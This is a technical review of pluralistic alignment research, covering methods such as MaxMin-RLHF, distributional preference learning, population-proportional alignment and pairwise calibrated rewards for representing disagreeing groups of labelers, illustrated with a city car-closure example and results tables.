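Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, compared supervised training on distributions with reinforcement learning and found that supervised training can damage a small model. They were studying cases where models can describe a distribution but cannot sample from it. For example, they told a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that a coin had a 0.5% chance of landing heads and asked it for one toss. The model gave heads a probability of 68%, which fell to 4% after reinforcement learning.

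Their reward is the squared-error reward from *MaD-RL*, except that an answer does not count towards its own frequency. The table compares the two kinds of training on five types of distribution not used in either. The error is the median total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would produce by chance. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Model | Sampling error | MMLU | IFEval |
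|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised cross-entropy | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy fitted the training distributions more closely but lowered the model's scores by 10 points on MMLU and 23 on IFEval. The reinforcement learning runs included a KL penalty, which may have helped protect the model's other abilities. These results come from one small model, so they do not establish that survey training must cause this much damage, but a developer would need to check for it.

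In a second experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on GlobalOpinionQA questions and on draws of coloured balls from an urn, with the percentages stated in the prompt. Training removed between 80% and 92% of the sampling error on test prompts, but the model only had to match the stated percentages, so this result is not evidence that it can estimate people's opinions. When the prompts omitted the percentages and the model had to infer them from details such as the respondent's country, training still removed between 56% and 69% of the error. The model's general knowledge score fell by 2.1 points this time.

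### Combining predictions from an unchanged model

Some methods leave the main model's weights unchanged, which suits commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six small models on news and social media from the political left, centre and right. Each small model generates a comment on the survey question, and the main model predicts the answers six times, each time with a different comment in its prompt. The final distribution is a weighted average of the six predictions.

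On GlobalOpinionQA, this lowered the average Jensen-Shannon distance by 14.9% across the models tested, and from 0.435 to 0.316 for the aligned version of ChatGPT. The gain was largest for the United States and smallest for Nigeria, as one would expect from mainly American sources. For the unaligned Llama-2-13B, the distance for Nigeria rose from 0.274 to 0.296. Adding a small model trained on descriptions of African culture reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7% without harming the fit for other countries. A developer can therefore add a missing community later if suitable text exists.

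Averaging comments can produce inaccurate proportions. Suh and colleagues tested the method on OpinionQA and measured a Wasserstein distance of 0.285, worse than the 0.178 from treating every option as equally likely. However, the method identified the most popular answer more often than plain prompting did.

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the community models with descriptions of people. The method lists combinations of demographic traits, always including age and gender and adding education, religion or ethnicity when a language model classifies them as relevant to the question. It then generates several perspectives for each combination, predicts an answer distribution from each perspective and averages the distributions. The method uses population statistics but no survey answers.

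The researchers compared it with a method by Cao and colleagues (2025) that fine-tunes a model on the share of survey respondents who chose each answer. They trained on 730 GlobalOpinionQA questions and tested on 1,191 others. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distances.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the country | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
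| *Modular Pluralism* | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Fine-tuning on survey shares | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| *Demographic Pluralism* | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Fine-tuning produced both the best result and the worst. Its score for Qwen2.5-7B is worse than the untrained model's, which suggests that something went wrong in that run, and there was only one run per model. The paper reports reading the answer probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which would turn a 60–40 split into about 98–2. If this temperature was used for every method, it would penalise methods that rely on a single prediction and favour those that average many. But such a severe distortion is hard to reconcile with the good score for Mistral-7B, so the temperature may not explain the other scores.

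Weighting the demographic groups equally gave slightly better results than weighting them by population, because the predictions tended to be worse for larger groups. Generating only one perspective per group did the most harm on GlobalOpinionQA, so much of the method's benefit seems to come from averaging varied predictions. Wu and colleagues warn that the generated people may be stereotypes. The method also uses a language model to remove combinations of traits that it rates as implausible, which can exclude real minorities.

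### From survey options to written answers

Preference training shapes long answers, which may not change when a model learns better probabilities for the letters of survey options. Jo asked the OpinionQA-trained model eight open questions, 100 times each, including what it thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare. Its answers showed no discernible difference from the original model's. A model could therefore split 60–40 on a multiple-choice question about cars and still argue for closure every time it writes a paragraph.

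By contrast, Dierking and colleagues found that multiple-choice training also shifted their models' prose when they trained the models towards one side of a value. They trained towards the same side on every question, whereas survey shares favour different sides on different questions. Training on survey shares may therefore teach no general attitude that could carry over into prose. The results may also differ because Jo's model was much smaller.

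Survey answers also measure something different from a labeler's preference between two texts. A resident who supports closure may still prefer a careful argument against it to a careless one in favour, or may want an answer that covers both sides. Survey answers cannot replace comparisons, because a developer cannot use the 60% figure to judge which of two texts is clearer or more accurate.

Survey percentages could supply the target distribution for stance-distribution matching, while the reward model ranks the texts within each stance. Survey designers select and weight respondents to represent a population, so these percentages are more likely to represent the public than the votes of whoever happened to label the data. None of the survey studies tested this combination.

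The target would still include only the answers the survey offered. If residents could choose only "for" or "against", closure with exemptions would have no share, however many people wanted it. Preference training after a survey stage could also undo some of its effect, since in OLMo-2 the distance between sampled answers and a stated target grew during both DPO and reinforcement learning. A developer would probably have to keep the survey target in place throughout preference training.

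## MaxMin-RLHF: serving the worst-served group first

A survey may find that 60% of a city's residents want to close the centre to cars, and labelers comparing two answers may split the same way. Neither figure shows whether the other 40% are also outvoted on every other issue. A reward model fitted to pooled votes also can't be used to distinguish two groups with firm opposing views from a population that wavers. To protect a minority, a training method has to recover some of the information that pooling discards.

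### What one reward model learns from people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a labeler's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeler is. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most users and badly harms those who need the money.

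The paper proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their average win rate against the alternatives. This is the Borda count, a voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer.

Suppose 60% of labelers rank full closure first, closure with exemptions second and the present rules last. The other 40% rank closure with exemptions first, the present rules second and full closure last. The table shows how often each answer wins.

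| Answer | Against full closure | Against exemptions | Against present rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full closure | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Exemptions | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Present rules | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores rank exemptions first, about 0.31 points above full closure, even though most people prefer full closure to every other option. The scores predict that 58% of labelers prefer exemptions to full closure, but only 40% do. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives every option equal probability, the best policy recommends exemptions about 95% of the time.

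This outcome depends on including the present rules as a candidate, even though nobody ranks them first. Without them, full closure wins 60–40. Labelers can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. If just over a third of the majority falsely ranked exemptions below the present rules, full closure would win.

Win rates also don't measure how strongly people prefer an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which one answer has an average value of 6, compared with 2.8 and 2 for its rivals, and wins 60% of the vote against each, yet the reward model ranks it second. No algorithm can reliably correct this from comparisons alone. Suppose half of the labelers value an answer three points above the alternative and half value it one point below. In a second population, half value it one point above and half three points below.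 Both populations split 50–50, but the answer is better on average in the first and worse in the second.

Giving more weight to strong preferences risks handing control to the people with the most extreme views. Pooling preferences is less of a problem when the disagreement is random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Under mild conditions, the reward model then ranks answers in order of their average value.

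### A reward model that reports disagreement

Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. One version estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so the formula gives the probability that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

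Estimating the spread requires comparisons between many pairs of answers. For a single pair, a gap of 0.25 between the means with a combined standard deviation of 1 predicts the same 60–40 split as a gap of 2.5 with a combined standard deviation of 10. Across many pairs, an answer that sometimes beats very popular answers and sometimes loses to very unpopular ones probably has a wide spread.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method with reward models based on Llama-2-7B. Half of the comparisons were labeled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and the reward model's input did not show which goal applied. The original prompts revealed the goal, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data for the opposite goal. They measured r², the share of variation in scores that the answers explain. In the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for harmlessness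 data alone and 0.53 for the mixture. A developer can therefore use a low r² as a warning that the labels combine conflicting standards.

The spread can also guide training. On 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. The ten-score version did so 32% of the time when it ranked responses by their mean score, but only 13% when it ranked them by the first percentile of their scores. It judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

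On the car question, ranking answers by a low percentile would penalise strong arguments on both sides, because each has many opponents. The top-ranked answer might be a fair account of the disagreement, or it might just be bland. The method also estimates each answer's spread separately, so it does not show whether the same people dislike different answers, which is information needed to protect a group.

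### Finding the groups and raising the lowest reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, divide the labelers into groups with different preferences. They first prove a limit on what a single reward model can do for any one group. If group u makes up a share η(u) of the labelers, the pooled preference is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by these shares. The alignment gap is the penalised reward that group u loses when the policy comes from the pooled reward model instead of from the group's own. The theorem gives it a lower bound:

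gap ≥ λ · ε · (1 − η(u)) / (64 · β² · L · D²)

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, it is the total variation distance between their preferences. The constants λ, L and D are positive and depend on the reward model's features and the training objective. The guaranteed loss is larger when the group is smaller, its preferences are more distinctive, or the KL penalty is weaker.

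The theorem assumes that each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model, that rewards are linear in a fixed set of bounded features, and that data are unlimited. With more than two groups, group u must also differ from some comparison group more than any other group does. Neural reward models meet these assumptions only approximately, but the basic point doesn't depend on these assumptions.

The paper calls its theorem an "impossibility result", which is too strong if it suggests that more reward models would remove the gap. Each group's benchmark is a policy made for that group alone. If two groups want opposite answers, no single policy can meet both benchmarks, however many reward models are trained. Chakraborty and colleagues accept that learning the groups' rewards is only half of the task, because somebody must still decide how to combine them.

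MaxMin-RLHF finds the groups by expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when some information is missing, in this case each labeler's group. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm then assigns each labeler to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that labeler's choices together. If one model gives three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.50. If another gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the product is 0.02, so the labeler joins the first group. Each reward model then trains on its own group's comparisons, and the two steps repeat until the models stop changing significantly. The method needs no demographic information, but the data must record which labeler made each choice.

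The policy then maximises

min over groups u of E[ r_u(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

At each step, the algorithm estimates each group's average reward under the current policy, then updates the policy to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average. That group may change from one step to the next.

In the first experiment, GPT-2, a small early language model, completed film reviews. In 80% of the comparisons the simulated labelers preferred positive reviews, and in 20% they preferred short ones. Training with one reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The majority did not object to short reviews, so training with one reward model failed to meet a minority preference that could have been met with little loss to the majority.

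The larger experiments used GPT-4 to simulate labelers with different preferences. The table shows how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices as the groups became less equal in size.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority two to one, the reward model was already no better than chance at predicting the minority's preferences. With 60 simulated labelers split evenly between the groups, the expectation-maximisation algorithm assigned every labeler to the correct group by the fourth round.

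Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the original model's from each group's point of view. The next table gives the win rates for three pairs of groups. The second group in each pair is the one that became the minority in the unequal mixes.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
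|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Compared with a single reward model trained on the 10:1 mix, MaxMin-RLHF raised the second group's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the first group's. This comparison is probably too generous, because the paper describes group discovery only for equal groups, and it seems that MaxMin-RLHF was not applied to the 10:1 mix. Compared with the single reward model trained on equal groups, the gain was 2 to 8 points. The results are consistent in direction, but their size is very uncertain because the evaluation used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about 14 points.

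### Should a tenth of the people get half the answers?

In these experiments, one policy could please both groups. The objective behaves quite differently when they want opposite things. Suppose 90% of labelers want answers in favour of closing the centre and 10% want answers against. Each group gets a reward of 1 for the answer it wants and 0 for the other. If the policy argues for closure with probability q, and the KL penalty is negligible, the average reward is

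0.9 · q + 0.1 · (1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8 · q

This is highest when q is 1, so the policy always outputs an argument for closure. Max-min instead maximises the smaller of q and 1 − q, which is highest when q is 0.5, so half of the policy's answers support each side. The split would be the same if the minority made up 1% of labelers, because the objective does not include group size.

Chakraborty and colleagues base the objective on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which says that a society should maximise the welfare of its worst-off members. The rule is attractive when a small group has much more at stake. If the 10% are disabled residents who would lose access to the centre, the size of the group seems a poor measure of how much their interests should count. But the rewards are learned from choices between texts, which don't show how much a closure would harm the people choosing.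 The algorithm would treat the 10% the same way if they simply liked driving.

The split also depends on the number of groups. With three groups that each want a different answer, max-min gives each answer a third of the time. If the opponents of closure split into two groups with incompatible demands, the share of answers supporting the 90% would fall from a half to a third. A group that wants people to slash drivers' tyres would have the same claim as any other group, unless the developer excluded it.

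A small group should therefore not get half of the answers just because it disagrees with everyone else. When the conflict is only one of opinion, a 90–10 split is easier to defend.

The case for max-min is stronger when both groups can accept the same answer. Suppose closure with exemptions gives each group a reward of 0.7. Maximising the average still chooses full closure every time, with an average reward of 0.9. Max-min chooses exemptions every time, because 0.7 is better than the 0.5 that each group gets from an even split. It could choose an answer that fairly presents both sides for the same reason. Max-min would then use the 50–50 split only when the groups have no acceptable answer in common.

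Even so, the guarantee applies to a group's average reward across all prompts. A policy's answers about cars could leave out the minority's preferences if the group liked its answers on other subjects enough to make up for it.

Max-min also compares rewards between groups, which pairwise choices do not justify. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores fits its choices equally well, but the group may then never count as the worst served. The choice of zero point can therefore decide the result. Suppose one group prefers closure 60–40, a gap of 0.405 points, and the other opposes it 99–1, a gap of 4.6 points. A max-min model gives the pro-closure answer 92% of the time if each group's less favoured answer scores zero, but 50% of the time if each group's two scores average zero.

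*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) acknowledges that the Bradley-Terry model leaves this constant undetermined for each group. It resolves this by assuming that rewards are linear in fixed features. This makes the comparison mathematically well defined, but it doesn't show that one point of reward represents the same benefit to people in both groups.

### When the worst-served group is also rare

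Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities, ranging from 1% to 20% of the data. As before, the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority short ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as the minority's share shrank. The minority needed about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

The failure came from the difficulty of estimating what a small group wants from very few comparisons. Sorting labelers into the wrong groups was not the cause, because the researchers assumed that group membership was known. In the theory, the bound on the error of a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If a group provides 1% of 10,000 comparisons, it provides 100, and its error bound is about ten times what it would be if all 10,000 came from that group. MaxMin-RLHF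 may then optimize a reward that does not reflect what the group wants. Having to discover the groups as well would presumably make the problem harder, since a few unusual labelers could easily end up in the majority's cluster.

Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, relies on preferences that the groups have in common. It adds a layer to the reward model that learns a small number of traits from everyone's comparisons. Each group's reward is then a weighted mixture of those traits:

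θ_u = B · w_u

B is the shared layer, w_u contains the weights for group u, and θ_u contains the group's resulting reward parameters. On the car question, supporters and opponents probably both value clarity and accuracy. The shared layer could learn to recognise these traits from all the data, so the opponents' few comparisons would mainly determine how much weight each trait gets. A concern that only the minority has, such as access for disabled residents, would still be hard to learn.

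The theory's error bound is a stronger claim than this, because it depends on the size of the whole dataset and not on the size of the group. Taken literally, the bound would cover even a group that had made no comparisons, but it cannot hold in that case because nothing in the data could determine the group's weights. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method.

For the main film review test, the researchers changed the preferences so that the groups had something in common. The majority now wanted short reviews, and the minority's score gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. The table gives average scores on the test prompts, including figures for the majority from an extended version of the paper by Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025). "Shared" means SharedRep-RLHF.

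| Minority share | Minority, MaxMin | Minority, shared | Majority, MaxMin | Majority, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |

The shared layer raised both groups' scores at every share and helped the minority most when it was rarest. A policy trained with the true scores reached 0.808 for the minority and 0.848 for the majority, so a sizeable gap remained. The majority's results were less clear when measured by win rate against that policy. Judged by the majority's preferences, MaxMin-RLHF beat the policy more often than SharedRep-RLHF did at minority shares of 1%, 5% and 10%.

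On school mathematics problems, the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted guided, step-by-step reasoning. Both groups also gave some weight to correct answers. With a 5% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from 0.137 to 0.288. But MaxMin-RLHF did better than SharedRep-RLHF with a 15% minority (0.317 compared with 0.277) and a 20% minority (0.296 compared with 0.270). Separate reward models may work better once a group has enough data. But MaxMin-RLHF also did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which a shortage of data alone cannot explain. Chance differences between training runs may account for some of these results.

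Mukherjee and colleagues also tested a dialogue task in which the majority was the worst-served group. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score slightly, from −0.038 to 0.017. The majority's average, which max-min is supposed to raise, fell from −0.119 to −0.329, although the majority's win rate against the policy trained with true scores rose from 41% to 43%.

All of these groups were artificial, and their preferences followed a formula. Real minorities are less uniform, and a developer may not know who belongs to them. If membership is known, a simpler remedy is to collect more comparisons from the small group. In ordinary RLHF, this would give the group more weight. Under max-min, it would only make the estimate of the group's preferences more accurate, because the objective doesn't depend on how many labelers each group has. The developer would still have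 to recruit labelers from the group, and existing labeler pools include very few members of some groups.

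## Population-proportional alignment: giving each group its share

Under the max-min rule, a group's share of the answers doesn't depend on its size, so opponents of the car ban could get half of the answers even if they made up only 1% of the labelers. The obvious alternative is to give each group a share proportional to its size. That requires an estimate of each group's size, but preference datasets often record only which of two answers won. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work out how much can be inferred about group sizes from these comparisons and build a training method on the result.

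### Estimating group sizes from votes

They define a group as everyone who ranks the same answer first. Members of a group vote for their favourite in every comparison that includes it, so the favourite's share of the vote can never fall below the group's share of the population. An answer's worst result is therefore an upper limit on the size of its group:

u_i = the lowest P(i beats j) over all other answers j

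The method gives each of the M answers a probability in proportion to this limit:

π(i) = u_i / (u_1 + … + u_M)

With two answers and a 60–40 vote, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, and the policy splits 60–40, as it would under preference matching. With more answers, the methods differ. In the earlier city example, 60% of labelers rank full closure first, exemptions second and the present rules last, while 40% rank exemptions first, the present rules second and full closure last. The worst pairwise results are 60% for full closure, 40% for exemptions and zero for the present rules. These add up to 1, so the policy matches the true shares of first choices exactly. Preference matching would recommend exemptions about 51% of the time, full closure 38% and the present rules 11%, because the reward model's scores follow the Borda count.

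The limits are not always exact. Suppose a northern and a southern city each choose between answers A, B and C. In the northern city, a third of people rank them A, B, C, a third B, A, C, and a third C, A, B. In the southern city, two thirds rank them A, B, C and a third C, B, A. In both cities, A beats B and C, and B beats C, each by two to one. No method that uses only these pairwise results can distinguish the cities. Kim and colleagues hedge by giving A half of the answers and B and C a quarter each. In the southern city, B gets a quarter of the answers even though nobody ranks it first.

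A developer can calculate the worst possible mismatch from the votes. Each group gets at least 1/(u_1 + … + u_M) of its proper share, which is three quarters in both cities. The guarantee can be much weaker in other populations. If every comparison splits evenly, half the population may rank one particular answer first while the other half ranks it last. Kim and colleagues use this case to prove that, with M answers, no method can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all populations. With 20 answers, a group that makes up half the population might get only 5% of the output.

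Having several wordings of the same view distorts the result, as it does under preference matching. Suppose labelers favour closure 60–40, and there are ten equally good texts supporting it but only one opposing it. Each supporting text has a worst result of 50%, which it gets when compared with another supporting text, while the opposing text has a worst result of 40%. The rule then gives closure 93% of the answers, unless the developer applies it to stances instead of texts.

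### What the axioms require

Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences, judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties a rule should have whatever the votes are. Kim and colleagues use two standard axioms. Monotonicity requires that an answer's probability not fall when some people move it up their rankings. Pareto efficiency requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer be at least as probable.

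They add two of their own. Population-proportional alignment requires the policy to give each group's favourite at least a fraction α of the group's share, where α is positive and may vary with the population. Population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, so only a group containing everybody could raise its favourite to 100%.

The comparison includes Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy.

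| Rule | Monotonicity | Pareto efficiency | Proportional alignment | Bounded manipulability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF without a KL penalty | yes | yes | no | no |
| NLHF | no | yes | no | no |
| Favourite of a randomly chosen person | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shares in proportion to u | yes | yes | yes | yes |

NLHF and RLHF without a penalty both fail at proportional alignment because they give the majority's answer every time, even when the vote is 51–49. Choosing a random person's favourite answer would be perfectly proportional, but it requires knowing people's first choices, which pairwise votes do not reveal.

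However, the axioms are easy to satisfy. A policy that ignored the votes and gave every answer the same probability would satisfy all four as the paper defines them, with α equal to 1/M. The important difference is the size of α. In simulated populations with 20 answers, the guaranteed fraction averaged 0.34 for Kim and colleagues' method and 0.05 for the policy that ignores the votes.

An example shows how the proportional rule protects against manipulation. Suppose 30% of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. RLHF without a penalty always gives A, but if the 45% falsely put A last, it always gives B. Under the proportional rule, the same lie raises B's probability from 36% to only 45%, the group's true share.

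Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. Many voting theorists think an answer that beats every other answer in pairwise votes, called a Condorcet winner, should win outright. On a question that splits people 60–40, the minority's answer would then never be chosen. Kim and colleagues therefore offer an adjustable rule that chooses answers with probabilities proportional to u · exp(s · u). Setting s = 0 gives the proportional rule, and increasing s moves it towards always choosing the Condorcet winner.

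### Tests on films, colours and chat prompts

The clearest test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The researchers sampled 100,000 pairwise votes from the rankings, applied each rule and compared the outcome with the true first choices. RLHF and NLHF recommended films that beat a randomly chosen film 78% and 77% of the time, but at least one group got none of its share. The proportional rule's recommendations won only 60% of the time, but its worst-served group got 49% of its share. The upper limits were loose here, averaging 0.189 and adding up to about 3.8 instead of 1, so the votes alone would have guaranteed each group only about 26% of its share.

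For language models, the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated labelers. In one dataset, 1,000 labelers ranked ten colours. In the others, labelers were split 80/20, with the majority wanting either answers suited to a schoolchild rather than a PhD student, or a friendly style rather than an unfriendly one. Win rates are against the original model, and the last two columns show what fraction of its proper share the worst-served group got.

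| Test | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Worst-served group, proportional | Worst-served group, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 62% | 86% | 9% | 0% |
| Expertise | 76% | 77% | 14% | 13% |
| Style | 84% | 85% | 50% | 38% |

These results fall well short of the theory. A model that named the ten colours at random would give every group at least 10% of its share, slightly more than the trained model did. With only two groups, the rule's target is an exact 80–20 split, yet in the expertise test one group got about a seventh of its share. Errors by the model that classified the answers may explain part of the gap in the expertise and style tests, and the KL penalty used in training may have contributed in all three tests. Kim and colleagues describe the experiments as initial evidence that the method can scale, which seems generous for the expertise test.

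### Several reward functions instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep labelers' disagreement in the reward model by replacing the single reward function with a weighted set of them. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of reward functions that score one answer higher equals the share of labelers who prefer it.

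Five equally weighted reward functions can do this for the 60–40 city. Only the order of the scores within each row matters.

| Reward function | Full closure | Exemptions | Present rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −4.0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Functions 1 to 3 rank full closure above exemptions, and functions 4 and 5 rank it below, which matches the labelers' 60–40 vote. Full closure also ranks above the present rules in three of the five functions, and exemptions rank above them in all five, which matches the labelers' votes on those pairs too.

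The developer then trains one policy on each reward function. If the system picks a policy at random for each request, it achieves distributional pluralism. When each policy's response supports its highest-scoring answer, 60% of responses support full closure and 40% support exemptions. Alternatively, the system could show all five policies' answers side by side or choose the policy that best fits a user's stated view.

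The set of reward functions does not have to grow with the population. Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep the average squared error in the vote shares at or below ε. This is because, if k randomly chosen labelers each supplied a reward function, the expected squared error on a pair with vote share p would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five functions would therefore keep the typical error to at most ten percentage points in a city of any size.

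The theorem shows that such a set exists, but finding it is hard because nobody observes the labelers' reward functions. The researchers also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even for a single prompt with known vote shares. Their practical method builds an approximate set one reward model at a time. Each new model trains on the remaining errors, and the algorithm then readjusts all the weights. The method requires several labelers' votes on each pair, but not their identities.

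The researchers built a set of eight reward models, based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, for each of four datasets. Three datasets contained human votes, with an average of 3.5 to 7.6 labelers per pair, and the fourth used scores from ten other models. On new prompts, sets of two to four reward models often had a lower error than any single model could achieve by predicting a unanimous vote on every pair, and the gains levelled off at about six models. That single-model baseline is easy to beat, because predicting a unanimous vote for the majority answer gives a squared error of 0.16 when the vote is 60–40, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model can predict 60–40 exactly. The reward models did rank answers differently from one another, which a single model cannot do. But the researchers compared those rankings without training the separate policies, so the tests don't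 show what mix of answers users would see.

Reward functions calibrated on pairs can also get people's first choices wrong. Those that copy the northern city's residents are perfectly calibrated for the southern city too, but they would recommend B there a third of the time even though nobody in that city ranks it first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking labelers to rank several answers or pick the best of them.

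They also show that a developer can drop extreme reward functions with a limited loss of calibration. This could exclude the people the method is meant to include. If a population splits 90–10 on every pair, a reward function that always matches the minority's preference will differ from a random labeler's choice 90% of the time, so it could count as extreme.

### How well does RLHF serve people on average?

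A weaker demand on preference training is that people should be satisfied with the answers on average, whatever happens to each group. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, argue that ordinary RLHF can fail even at this. They assume that each labeler places a value v between 0 and 1 on every answer and chooses between two answers with the probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ( κ · ( v(A) − v(B) ) )

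κ measures how reliably labelers choose the answer they value more. The paper writes it as β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. With κ at 5, a labeler who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A 99% of the time. If the difference is only 0.1, the labeler chooses A 62% of the time.

A method's distortion is the best average value any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, in the worst possible population. The permitted policies are those within a chosen KL divergence of the reference model. A distortion of 1 is ideal, and a distortion of 2 means people may get half the average value that was possible. The table shows how distortion grows when κ is large.

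| Method | No limit on KL divergence | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one vote per labeler | κ/2 | κ/2 |
| NLHF | κ/2 | κ/2 |
| RLHF | at least κ, at most of order κ² | at least exponential in κ |

Some loss is unavoidable because votes don't reliably show how much people care. Suppose κ is 5 and 20% of labelers value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority almost always votes for the special answer, while the majority votes against it only somewhat more often than not, so every comparison splits almost exactly 50–50. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but no method can identify it from the votes. With many answers, a method will usually pick one of the others and lose a factor of about 2.5 in average value.

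The exponential loss for RLHF comes from a different example, with three answers. Most labelers value answer C at 1, A slightly and B not at all, while a tiny minority values only B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, and the minority prefers B to C so consistently that B wins slightly more often against C than A does. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although A is worth far more on average. C has the highest score, but the policy can rarely give it because the reference model almost never writes C and the KL limit keeps the policy close to that model. RLHF therefore chooses B over A, which hurts the majority.

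The example depends on an answer that fills the comparisons but that the reference model hardly ever writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two distributions match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues address this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), which shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper. They find that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and is not inherent in RLHF. For a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion grows roughly as κ · B, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the reference model. Even a thousandfold mismatch therefore gives a B of only about 7. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. They conclude that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down.

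The reply is convincing about the exponential result, though it analyses a version of RLHF that caps the rewards. It applies best when the model being trained writes the candidate answers, as was mostly the case for InstructGPT, and is less reassuring for developers who train on comparisons of other models' answers. It also doesn't remove the unavoidable loss, and even the best method can lose a factor of 2.5 when κ is 5.

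### Good averages and unserved groups

Neither side of this dispute offers a minority much protection. In the earlier case, 90% of labelers want arguments for closure and 10% want arguments against. Always arguing for closure gives the best possible average, 0.9, so its distortion for this population is 1, the best possible score, even though 10% of people never get the arguments they want.

A proportional policy would lower the average to 0.82. It would also help members of the minority less than its name suggests. Their view would still appear, but each of them would get the answer they don't want nine times out of ten.

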